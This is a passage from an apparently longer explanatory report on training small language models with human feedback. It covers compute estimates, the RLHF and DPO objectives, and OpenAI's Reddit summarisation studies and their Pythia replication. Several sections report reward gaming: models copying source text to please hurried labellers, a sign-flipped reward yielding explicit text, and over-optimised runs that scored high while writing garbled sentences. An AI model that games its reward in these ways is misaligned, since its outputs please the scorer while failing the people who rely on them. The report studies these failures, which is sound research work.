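# Steering small language models with human feedback: what it corrects and where it fails

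## Small models, human feedback and what counts as correct

A language model is a computer program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes an answer by picking one of these tokens, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers inside it. Developers set these by running very large amounts of text through the model and repeatedly changing the parameters slightly, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

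A model with no other training is a base model. It continues text, which is often not what a user wants. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. One remedy is training on human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the sort they preferred more likely.

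It is hard to say how much human feedback can correct in small models, meaning those with up to about 13 billion parameters and far less training compute than the leading models of their time. Small models learn less from their training text. When one gives a false answer, it may still have learned the true answer, which feedback can bring out, or it may never have learned it.

### What a small compute budget is

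Researchers usually measure training compute as the number of additions and multiplications in the training run. For a language model a short formula estimates it:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens of training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the 6. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a prediction takes 2 operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, another 4. The estimate ignores attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones. In models like GPT-3, attention typically takes less than 10% of the total operations, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3.

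OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, each on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 1.3 billion × 300 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations, for the version with 1.3 billion parameters and about 3.2 × 10²³ for the version with 175 billion. OpenAI's own totals, which use unrounded parameter counts, are 2.38 × 10²¹ and 3.14 × 10²³. The smaller model took less than 1% of the compute of the larger one. Yet in a well-known 2022 result, judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

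Small models have since moved far up this scale because their developers train them on much more text. The Llama, SmolLM3 and Qwen3 rows below come from *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that applies the same rule to a set of open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The other two recent rows are calculated from the developers' token counts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained in three stages on up to 6.05 trillion tokens in total, and *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) covers a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Bilibili.

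| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 1.3B | 1.3 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.8% |
| Index-1.9B | 1.9 billion | 2.8 trillion | 3.2 × 10²² | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 9 trillion | 5.4 × 10²² | 17% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ | 60% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6.05 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 80% |
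| GPT-3 175B | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 540% |

Qwen3-8B has about a twentieth as many parameters as the largest GPT-3, but its training took more than five times as much compute. Training a small model this heavily is an inefficient use of training compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters makes the best use of a fixed compute budget when trained on some 20 to 27 billion tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B was trained on more than 300 times that. A developer who expects to run a model very often has a reason to accept this inefficiency, since a smaller model costs less each time it runs.

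A parameter count is a poor guide to training compute unless the model's date is also given. Results on a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2020 may not hold for a later 1-billion-parameter model trained on thirty times as much text.

Parameter counts also vary with whether they include the embedding, the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left it out, while the 2022 work on compute-optimal training counted it. In a model of about 1.5 billion parameters built to Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 design, the embedding adds about 5%. In one of their small models, which has two layers and represents each token with 128 numbers, the embedding is about sixteen times as large as the rest of the model. The choice hardly matters at 7 billion parameters but can matter a good deal at 0.1 billion.

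Training on feedback adds computation, but the classic form adds very little. Imitating example answers takes 6 operations per parameter per token, the same as the original training. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training then rewards the good ones, takes more because the model has to produce the text first. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts one common version at 8 operations per parameter for each token written, or 10 if a frozen copy of the starting model also has to process the text. At the higher rate, a 1.3-billion-parameter model would take 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations to write and learn from 100,000 answers of 200 tokens each, about 1/9,000 of what its original training took.

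Recent runs use more compute. Ettinger and colleagues report that the main pretraining of their 32-billion-parameter model took 9.5 days on 512 processors and 35 days on 1,024. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning for its successor, Olmo 3.1, took about 28 days on 224 processors, some 15% of that pretraining in processor-days. That stage used rewards that a program can verify, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem, so it is a poor guide to the resources that human feedback requires.

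### The training steps

Most recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning, further training on example answers that the model learns to imitate. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y^\star$, training pushes down the quantity

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\!\left(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t}\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y^\star_t$ is the token in position $t$ of the example, $y^\star_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the model gives to the first thing after the second. The logarithm is the natural one. If the model gives the whole example a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6. At one in a million it is 13.8. Imitation therefore pulls hardest on answers that the model would hardly ever have produced, which is worth remembering when the later steps turn out to work the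 other way.

The next step is to collect preference pairs. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI systems rather than people.

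To turn choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which says how likely a judge is to prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

$r_1$ and $r_2$ are the hidden scores of the two answers. A score depends on both the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, so its full form is $r(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. With no gap, the judge picks either answer half the time. The judge picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time with a gap of 1, and 88% of the time with a gap of 2. The model treats disagreement between judges as noise around a single shared score, so it would represent two groups with firm and opposite preferences as one judge with no strong preference.

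A reward model estimates the hidden score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $y_w$ for the winning answer in a comparison, $y_l$ for the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all the pairs. The loss falls as winners score further above losers.

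The last step of classic RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, optimises the language model against those scores. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

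The first term is the average reward, over prompts $x$ from a training set $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ that the model itself writes. The second penalises the model for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the fine-tuned one. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answer it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. The reward is a stand-in for the judges, and past some point the answers get worse as the score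 rises, which is called over-optimisation.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way round the separate reward model. Their starting point is a known result about the objective above. Some algebra turns it, for a given prompt and a reward $r$, into

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

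where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the models match, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model under the objective. Nobody can compute it directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could write. But the formula can also run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model, and when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the loss for DPO, direct preference optimisation:

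$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The gain $g(y)$ of answer $y$ is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference model. It measures how much more likely the answer has become since tuning began. The loss falls when the winner has gained more than the loser, and each update gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

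In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO on sentiment, summaries and dialogue. Lambert, who has used DPO to build several open models, is less enthusiastic. He credits it with some 80% or more of the final performance, for far less trouble and expense. DPO has become standard for small models. Bilibili tuned the chat version of Index-1.9B with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and Ettinger and colleagues ran both steps on Olmo 3 before a stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

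### Bringing out what a model already has

Much of this work rests on the hope that feedback can bring out abilities a model has but does not show. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based a research proposal on this idea in 2021. Her main example was health advice. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and she thought it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. In practice, it tended to continue the prompt as a random internet user might. She wanted researchers to practise closing that gap with existing models, on tasks where no simple program can check success.

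Cotra proposed measuring progress by "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. The weaker group would give the feedback, using whatever tools helped, and the stronger group would only check the result. One commenter objected that people who cannot evaluate answers will reward the ones that look good. He compared them to a business owner who knows no law and needs a contract. Even with a lawyer who knows the law working from what the owner wants, the contract tends to be worse than one written by an owner who is also a lawyer. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem and thought it was a reason to do the research.

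Her argument took for granted a large model with knowledge to spare. For a small model that premise is exactly what is in doubt, and the formula for $\pi^*$ shows how much hangs on it. The best model under the objective takes each answer's old probability, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales. Suppose that all correct answers to some question have the same reward, that all wrong ones have a reward lower by $\Delta$, and that the reference model is correct with probability $p$. After tuning to the optimum it is correct with probability

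$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

If the reward gap is 2, judges pick the correct answer 88% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier is $e^4$, or about 55. A correct answer that the model gave 1% of the time before the feedback rises to about 36%. One that it gave once in a million times rises only to 0.0055%, or about once in 18,000, which is still too rare to matter in practice.

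The first case stops at 36%, even though the judges' view is clear, because the penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Always giving the correct answer would add almost 2 to the average reward but bring a penalty of 2.3, so the objective would be lower than with no tuning.

So the outcome depends heavily on $\beta$, as the next table shows for the same reward gap.

| Correct before tuning | After, $\beta = 0.5$ | After, $\beta = 0.25$ | After, $\beta = 0.1$ |
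|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 36% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0055% | 0.3% | 99.8% |

In the right-hand column, the penalty is weak enough for even the one-in-a-million answer to dominate. This result is unreliable in practice because real training only approximates the optimum, and does so worst for rare answers. An answer earns a reward only if the model writes it, and over 100,000 attempts at the question, a one-in-a-million answer has about a 10% chance of appearing even once. A weak penalty also lets the model move toward outputs where the reward model's scores mean little, and the multiplier works just as well for a wrong answer that happens to score high. Because all the answers depend on the same parameters, no update can raise the probability of one and leave the rest in exactly the same proportions.

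A person or a larger model can write the answer that the small model is missing, and supervised fine-tuning will then push the small model strongly towards it. DPO can also use pairs whose better answer came from another source. In those cases the tuned model's performance comes partly from the new text and partly from its earlier ability, and it is hard to tell how much the new text contributed when an experiment combines the training steps.

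According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a wider version of Cotra's premise, a model learns nearly everything in its original training, and later training mostly selects a manner of answering. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) note that the hypothesis has been easy to criticise because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Critics showed that performance on many tasks keeps rising through a lot of further training, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete. To replace the vague terms, Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when it has access to that model's parameters. The program must include any extra data, parameters or prompts it needs, so a short program means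 that the model already held most of what the task required.

They measured this on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, with models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Programs of about 151 kilobytes, the size of one photograph, were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. They also compared the two smaller models at different stages of training. A base model could score well, but reaching its best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, which covers everything that follows the original training, far shorter programs were enough.

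That is decent evidence for the premise at 3 and 7 billion parameters, in models trained on trillions of tokens, but it is weaker than it sounds for two reasons. First, a 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes, so a program of several gigabytes is not a small change. Second, the program's length doesn't include the work of finding the program, and human feedback has to do that work.

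Vergara-Browne and colleagues list Lambert among the critics because of an earlier text, but he now says their account matches his intuition. In his view, the base model sets a ceiling, and the goal of later training is to reach it. He leaves open whether very long runs of reinforcement learning teach the model something new or still only draw on what the base model already has.

### What counts as correct

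The reward in these formulas estimates what judges prefer, and none of the formulas has a term for truth. A model can therefore become more "correct" in the judges' sense while becoming less correct in others. "Correct" can have three separate meanings here: judges prefer the answer, the answer is true, or the answer is safe, meaning that it does not help or encourage anyone to do harm.

An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another. Someone with a cold who asks about leftover antibiotics may like a warm answer that tells them to go ahead, though antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause colds. An accurate recipe for a poison is true but unsafe. A model that refuses every question is safe, but few judges would prefer it. To measure preference, researchers report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks one model's answer over another's. A high win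 rate doesn't show that a model's answers are true or safe, so researchers test truth with questions that have known answers, and safety by counting harmful replies to prompts that invite them.

Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its answers about it. Feedback from a cross-section of the public would not correct this. If half of the judges prefer the false answer and half prefer the true one, the Bradley-Terry gap is zero and the multiplier is 1, so the optimal model is wrong as often as before.

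We also need to specify where a correction holds. The easiest test uses new prompts of the same kind as those in training, such as further posts from the same website. Success there shows that the model has learned more than a list of answers. This is also the only case that the objective directly covers, because it averages reward over prompts from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, and the optimum for each prompt does not depend on the other prompts.

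A harder test uses a different kind of prompt from those in training, such as one in another language, one on another subject, or a conversation when training used single questions. Researchers call this difference domain shift. The objective does not constrain the model's behavior on these prompts, so training affects it only because all prompts pass through the same parameters. A correction may or may not carry over, depending on whether the model handles the two kinds of prompt alike. This cannot be determined from the formula for $\pi^*$, so it has to be tested by experiment.

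Further training can undo a correction learned from human feedback. Developers often tune a finished model again for another purpose, and the penalty that kept it close to its reference model applied only during the earlier run. If a company trains the model on customer-service transcripts, the new loss doesn't include the old preferences. The correction survives only if the new training doesn't change the parameters that carry it, or if the transcripts happen to reinforce the same behaviour.

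## Summaries of Reddit posts: the first clear success

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and human judges preferred its summaries to those of a conventionally trained model ten times its size. A year earlier, some of the same researchers had tried to teach a smaller model to summarise, but it mostly copied from the source text.

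### The 2019 attempt

The earlier project started from GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in a version with 774 million parameters. As Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers from the company Scale AI read a piece of text with four possible continuations and picked the best. A reward model learned from these choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, extended from two answers to four:

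$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ is picked}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

The researchers then optimised GPT-2 against the reward model, using PPO and a KL penalty.

Two of the tasks were about style. GPT-2 had to continue a short passage from a novel, and labellers rewarded either positive, happy continuations or vividly descriptive ones. For each task, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and raising the number to 20,000 made little difference. Labellers preferred the tuned model to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Human feedback also worked better than a ready-made substitute, even for something as simple as a cheerful tone. Labellers preferred the happiness model 77% of the time to a version of GPT-2 tuned using a program that recognises positive product reviews.

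Summarising was harder. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons, collected during training so that labellers always saw recent output. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the tuned model's summaries to a supervised model's 97% of the time, and to those written by the people who posted 96% of the time. But the tuned model produced most of its summaries by copying whole sentences from the post. It copied even more from CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. The table combines the copying rates and the accuracy checks in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the same experiments. "Accurate" means that the researchers found nothing in the summary that the source did not support.

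| Version of GPT-2 | Sentences copied, Reddit | Accurate, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 4% | 6 of 30 | 8% | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 8 of 30 | 16% | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then feedback | 6% | 11 of 30 | 30% | 20 of 30 |
| Feedback only | 71% | 26 of 30 | 98% | 29 of 30 |

One explanation is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying. GPT-2 at this size could rarely paraphrase a post without getting something wrong. Even before tuning, though, it sometimes copied, and those summaries were accurate, so labellers picked them and training made copying more common. As in the formula for $\pi^*$, feedback multiplies the probability of behaviour that the model already shows.

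That account does not explain why labellers preferred copied text to accurate summaries written by people, which OpenAI put down to haste. Labellers can see at a glance that a summary repeats the source, so picking it saves them the work of checking a paraphrase. They even slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the tuned model's summaries. The researchers thought the human summaries were better, and they often disagreed with the labellers on other comparisons too. When choosing among four answers, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A researcher and a labeller agreed between 38% and 46% of the time, depending on the task and on which of the paper's two sets of figures is used.

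The copying model was selective about what it copied. On Reddit, its summaries began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "okay". Ziegler and colleagues did not attribute this to the feedback, because untuned GPT-2 skipped such openings too.

A programming mistake during the happiness task showed how literally the training follows its reward. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce the text labellers would have liked least. PPO maximises the score minus the KL penalty, and reversing that whole quantity would normally reward the model for drifting into gibberish. But the same mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the two reversals cancelled and the penalty still kept the text fluent. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually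 explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep, so they discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to halt an assembly line.

### Keeping the labellers close

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) described the second attempt in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They started with about 3 million Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary labelled TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). After filtering, they kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. More than half came from a single forum about relationships.

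They dropped the continuous collection of 2019, which had made quality hard to monitor, and instead sent comparisons to labellers in large batches between training rounds. Each comparison now involved two summaries. Before seeing the post, the labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeller then read the post and used a nine-point scale to record which summary was better and how confident they were. The summaries came from several models and from the original posters, and the released dataset holds 64,832 comparisons.

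The labellers, hired through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, earned an hourly wage rather than a fee per comparison, which reduced the incentive to hurry. They began with paid training on a shared set of examples, and for some comparisons they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. After that, 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a common pool, so the researchers could compare people's answers, discuss disagreements in a chat room or on video calls, and dismiss the weakest performers. Most batches also included some comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the posters' own, to check whether the labellers' standards were drifting. How often they chose one over the other stayed roughly constant.

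When comparing summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These rates can't be compared directly with the 2019 ones, because chance agreement with two options is 50%. But labellers now agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Across all the training comparisons, the estimated agreement was 73%. Using the majority view of three labellers would have made the labels more reliable, but Stiennon and colleagues usually paid for one opinion per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. They also found that discarding less confident answers, or answers from less reliable labellers, generally made the reward model worse.

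### A tenth of the size

The models used GPT-3's design and had been trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens. Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned versions with 1.3, 3, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters to imitate the posters' summaries. They then trained reward models on the comparisons and ran PPO on the 1.3- and 6.7-billion-parameter versions, each with a reward model of the same size.

Labellers chose between each model's summary and the one the poster had written. The 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on feedback won 61% of the time, and the supervised model ten times its size won 43%. These figures come from separate comparisons, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough idea of how the two models would have compared directly. The odds of beating the poster were 0.61/0.39, or 1.56, for the small model and 0.43/0.57, or 0.75, for the large one. The ratio is about 2.1, so labellers would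 have chosen the small model's summary about two times in three.

Longer summaries can hold more of the post, and the tuned models had learned to write close to the length limit. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a formula to all their comparisons,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(q_A - q_B + c\,\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

where $q$ is a number for the quality of each model or other source of summaries, $\ell$ is the length of a summary and $c$ measures how much labellers favoured length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves an estimate of the preference for quality alone. The correction lowered the tuned models' win rates by about 5 percentage points. That would put the 1.3-billion-parameter model at roughly 56%, still ahead of the posters, and it left the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65%. At the larger size, length explained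 around a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training.

Labellers also rated the tuned models above the supervised ones on specific qualities, using separate seven-point scales for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points. The gain was largest for coverage. The tuned models did not resort to copying the post. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's pairs of neighbouring words that appeared in the post in the same order. With feedback, this share rose from 49% to 53% at 1.3 billion parameters and fell from 49% to 46% at 6.7 billion.

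Better labelling probably contributed to that. In 2019, labellers had preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, whereas in 2020 simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts. But the 2020 models were also larger, and all of them had learned to imitate human summaries before the feedback began. When GPT-2 had also learned this first, it copied only 6% of its sentences, even with the hurried labellers.

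A bigger problem with the comparison is that the supervised models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written, good or bad, while the tuned models also benefited from thousands of hours of careful labelling. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have labellers spend the same time writing excellent summaries to train a supervised model. The result therefore shows that a model tuned with feedback beat one ten times its size trained to imitate ordinary Reddit summaries. It does not show whether labellers' time is better spent giving feedback or writing examples.

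Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model also required substantial computing time, about 320 GPU-days, which is equivalent to running one graphics processor for 320 days.

The reward models were good but made some odd errors, and the smaller one, with 1.3 billion parameters, made more than the larger, with 6.7 billion. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, both models scored the original higher well over 90% of the time. They were less reliable when labellers had improved a summary by shortening it. People preferred the shorter version about three times in four, and the larger model did so about two times in three. In another test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. This made the summaries worse, but the smaller model scored them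 higher about 66% of the time, and the larger about 25%. Requests for advice are common in the relationship posts that dominated the training data, so the smaller model may have learned to reward features of those posts as well as the qualities of a good summary. Such errors make over-optimisation possible, and it occurred in tests with an earlier reward model when the KL penalty was weak enough.

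### From Reddit posts to news articles

A test of domain shift followed. Stiennon and colleagues took the models tuned on Reddit posts and had them summarise articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, with no further training. Labellers scored the results from 1 to 7. Here they are with the average length of the summaries:

| Source of the summary | Parameters | Characters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
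| Untuned, with examples in the prompt | 6.7 billion | 142 | 4.60 |
| Supervised on Reddit | 1.3 billion | 138 | 4.26 |
| Supervised on Reddit | 6.7 billion | 127 | 4.41 |
| Feedback on Reddit | 1.3 billion | 166 | 4.86 |
| Feedback on Reddit | 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news | 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
| The news sites' own highlights | – | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | – | 475 | 6.23 |

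The 6.7-billion-parameter model tuned on Reddit feedback came within 0.15 points of one trained on news summaries, although its summaries were little more than half as long. The 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on feedback again did better than a larger supervised model. Supervised training on Reddit summaries carried over badly to news. At 6.7 billion parameters, the supervised model scored below the untuned one, which had sample summaries in its prompt.

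The difference in length makes the scores hard to interpret. Labellers gave longer summaries higher marks for coverage, so a model that learned brevity on Reddit was at a disadvantage on news. The news-trained model wrote summaries of widely varying length, and their scores rose by 0.37 points per 100 characters, which puts it at about 4.9 for a summary of 175 characters. At equal length, then, the model tuned on Reddit was probably the better of the two. Adjusting the score of the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model instead is less reliable. Its scores rose by 0.87 points per 100 characters, which would give about 6.3 at 300 characters, far ahead of the news-trained model, but its summaries varied in length by only about 30 characters around their average, so it almost never wrote one that long. Both estimates assume that length itself caused the difference in scores, when some articles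 may simply lend themselves to longer and better summaries.

The bottom row of the table casts doubt on the news sites' highlights as a yardstick, because three copied sentences beat both the highlights and every model. Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 of these comparisons, including 20 in which labellers had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of the 20, the highlights left out a key point, often because they assumed the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 they contained facts that were not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labellers had judged reasonably. Coming close to the highlights is therefore a modest achievement. The finding also lends some support to the 2019 labellers, at least on news, where researchers had faulted them for preferring copied sentences to the highlights.

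Some of what the reward models learned from Reddit posts also applied to news articles. On pairs of news summaries, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 66.5%, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. This transfer was between subjects, within one language and one task, and it may not hold for every training method. In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024), which used GPT-4 as the judge, DPO did worse than PPO when models trained on Reddit posts were tested on news.

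### The replication on Pythia

OpenAI released its comparisons and its 1.3-billion-parameter models, but for several years outsiders had trouble reproducing the training. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the training from scratch on Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size four times with different random seeds, which determine the starting values and the order of the data. They reused OpenAI's comparisons, so they tested the training method but not the labelling.

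Much of their paper lists small choices that can ruin a training run. For example, many programmers use the same symbol to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space. The training code ignores filler, so it ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to stop its summaries. Huang and colleagues used separate symbols. They also gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that failed to end within the limit, because the reward model's score is meaningful only at the end marker.

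The replication found the same main pattern, with larger models giving better summaries after tuning. Its 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter one. The best 6.9-billion-parameter model had a win rate of nearly 80% against the posters' summaries, but this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 61% because GPT-3.5 judged the summaries instead of a person. PPO again made the summaries longer, and the win rate rose with length, but at 6.9 billion parameters PPO also beat supervised training when the summaries were of similar length. The reward models transferred to news about as well as OpenAI's had, agreeing with labellers 62.7%, 66.5% and 68.6% of the time, from the smallest model to the largest.

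Huang and colleagues also looked at which words the tuning had changed. For sample summaries, they checked whether each token was the base model's top-ranked choice at that point, and most were. The changes clustered at the start of the summary and at the end, where the tuned model stopped and the base model would have rambled on. They took this as arguable evidence that the ability to summarise comes mostly from the original training. The test is weak, because once a summary has started well, even a mediocre model can often predict the next word.

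The 1-billion-parameter model was far less dependable. In two of its four runs, PPO moved it far from its starting point, to a KL divergence of about 50 in one run and 85 in the other. OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model had ended at 18 with the same penalty setting. These two runs earned higher rewards than the others, even after the penalty. But their summaries included whole sentences run together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the posters' summaries less than 20% of the time.

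The 1-billion-parameter reward model was the weakest of the three. It agreed with human labellers 63% of the time, compared with 69% for the largest, and on one batch of comparisons it did no better than chance. It agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, so using GPT-3.5 as the judge may have lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's scores even in the runs that did not collapse. The choice of judge does not explain the collapsed runs, which produced sentences without spaces.

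OpenAI's success at 1.3 billion parameters may be partly due to selection. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models with at least seven learning rates, which set the size of each parameter update, and between three and ten random seeds, then kept the model that did best on held-out comparisons. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and reported every run, including the failures.

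## A 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred to one of 175 billion

Stiennon and colleagues had tuned their models for a single task. OpenAI then applied the same training steps to the full mix of requests customers sent to GPT-3, and named the resulting models InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Its best-known finding is that labellers preferred the smallest version's answers to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

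### Labellers, prompts and rankings

About 40 contractors, hired through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. Because some requests were violent, political or abusive, OpenAI gave candidates a screening test. They had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, with about 75% agreement as an informal cut-off. They also had to write careful replies to delicate prompts. Of the 19 labellers who later filled in an anonymous survey, three-quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

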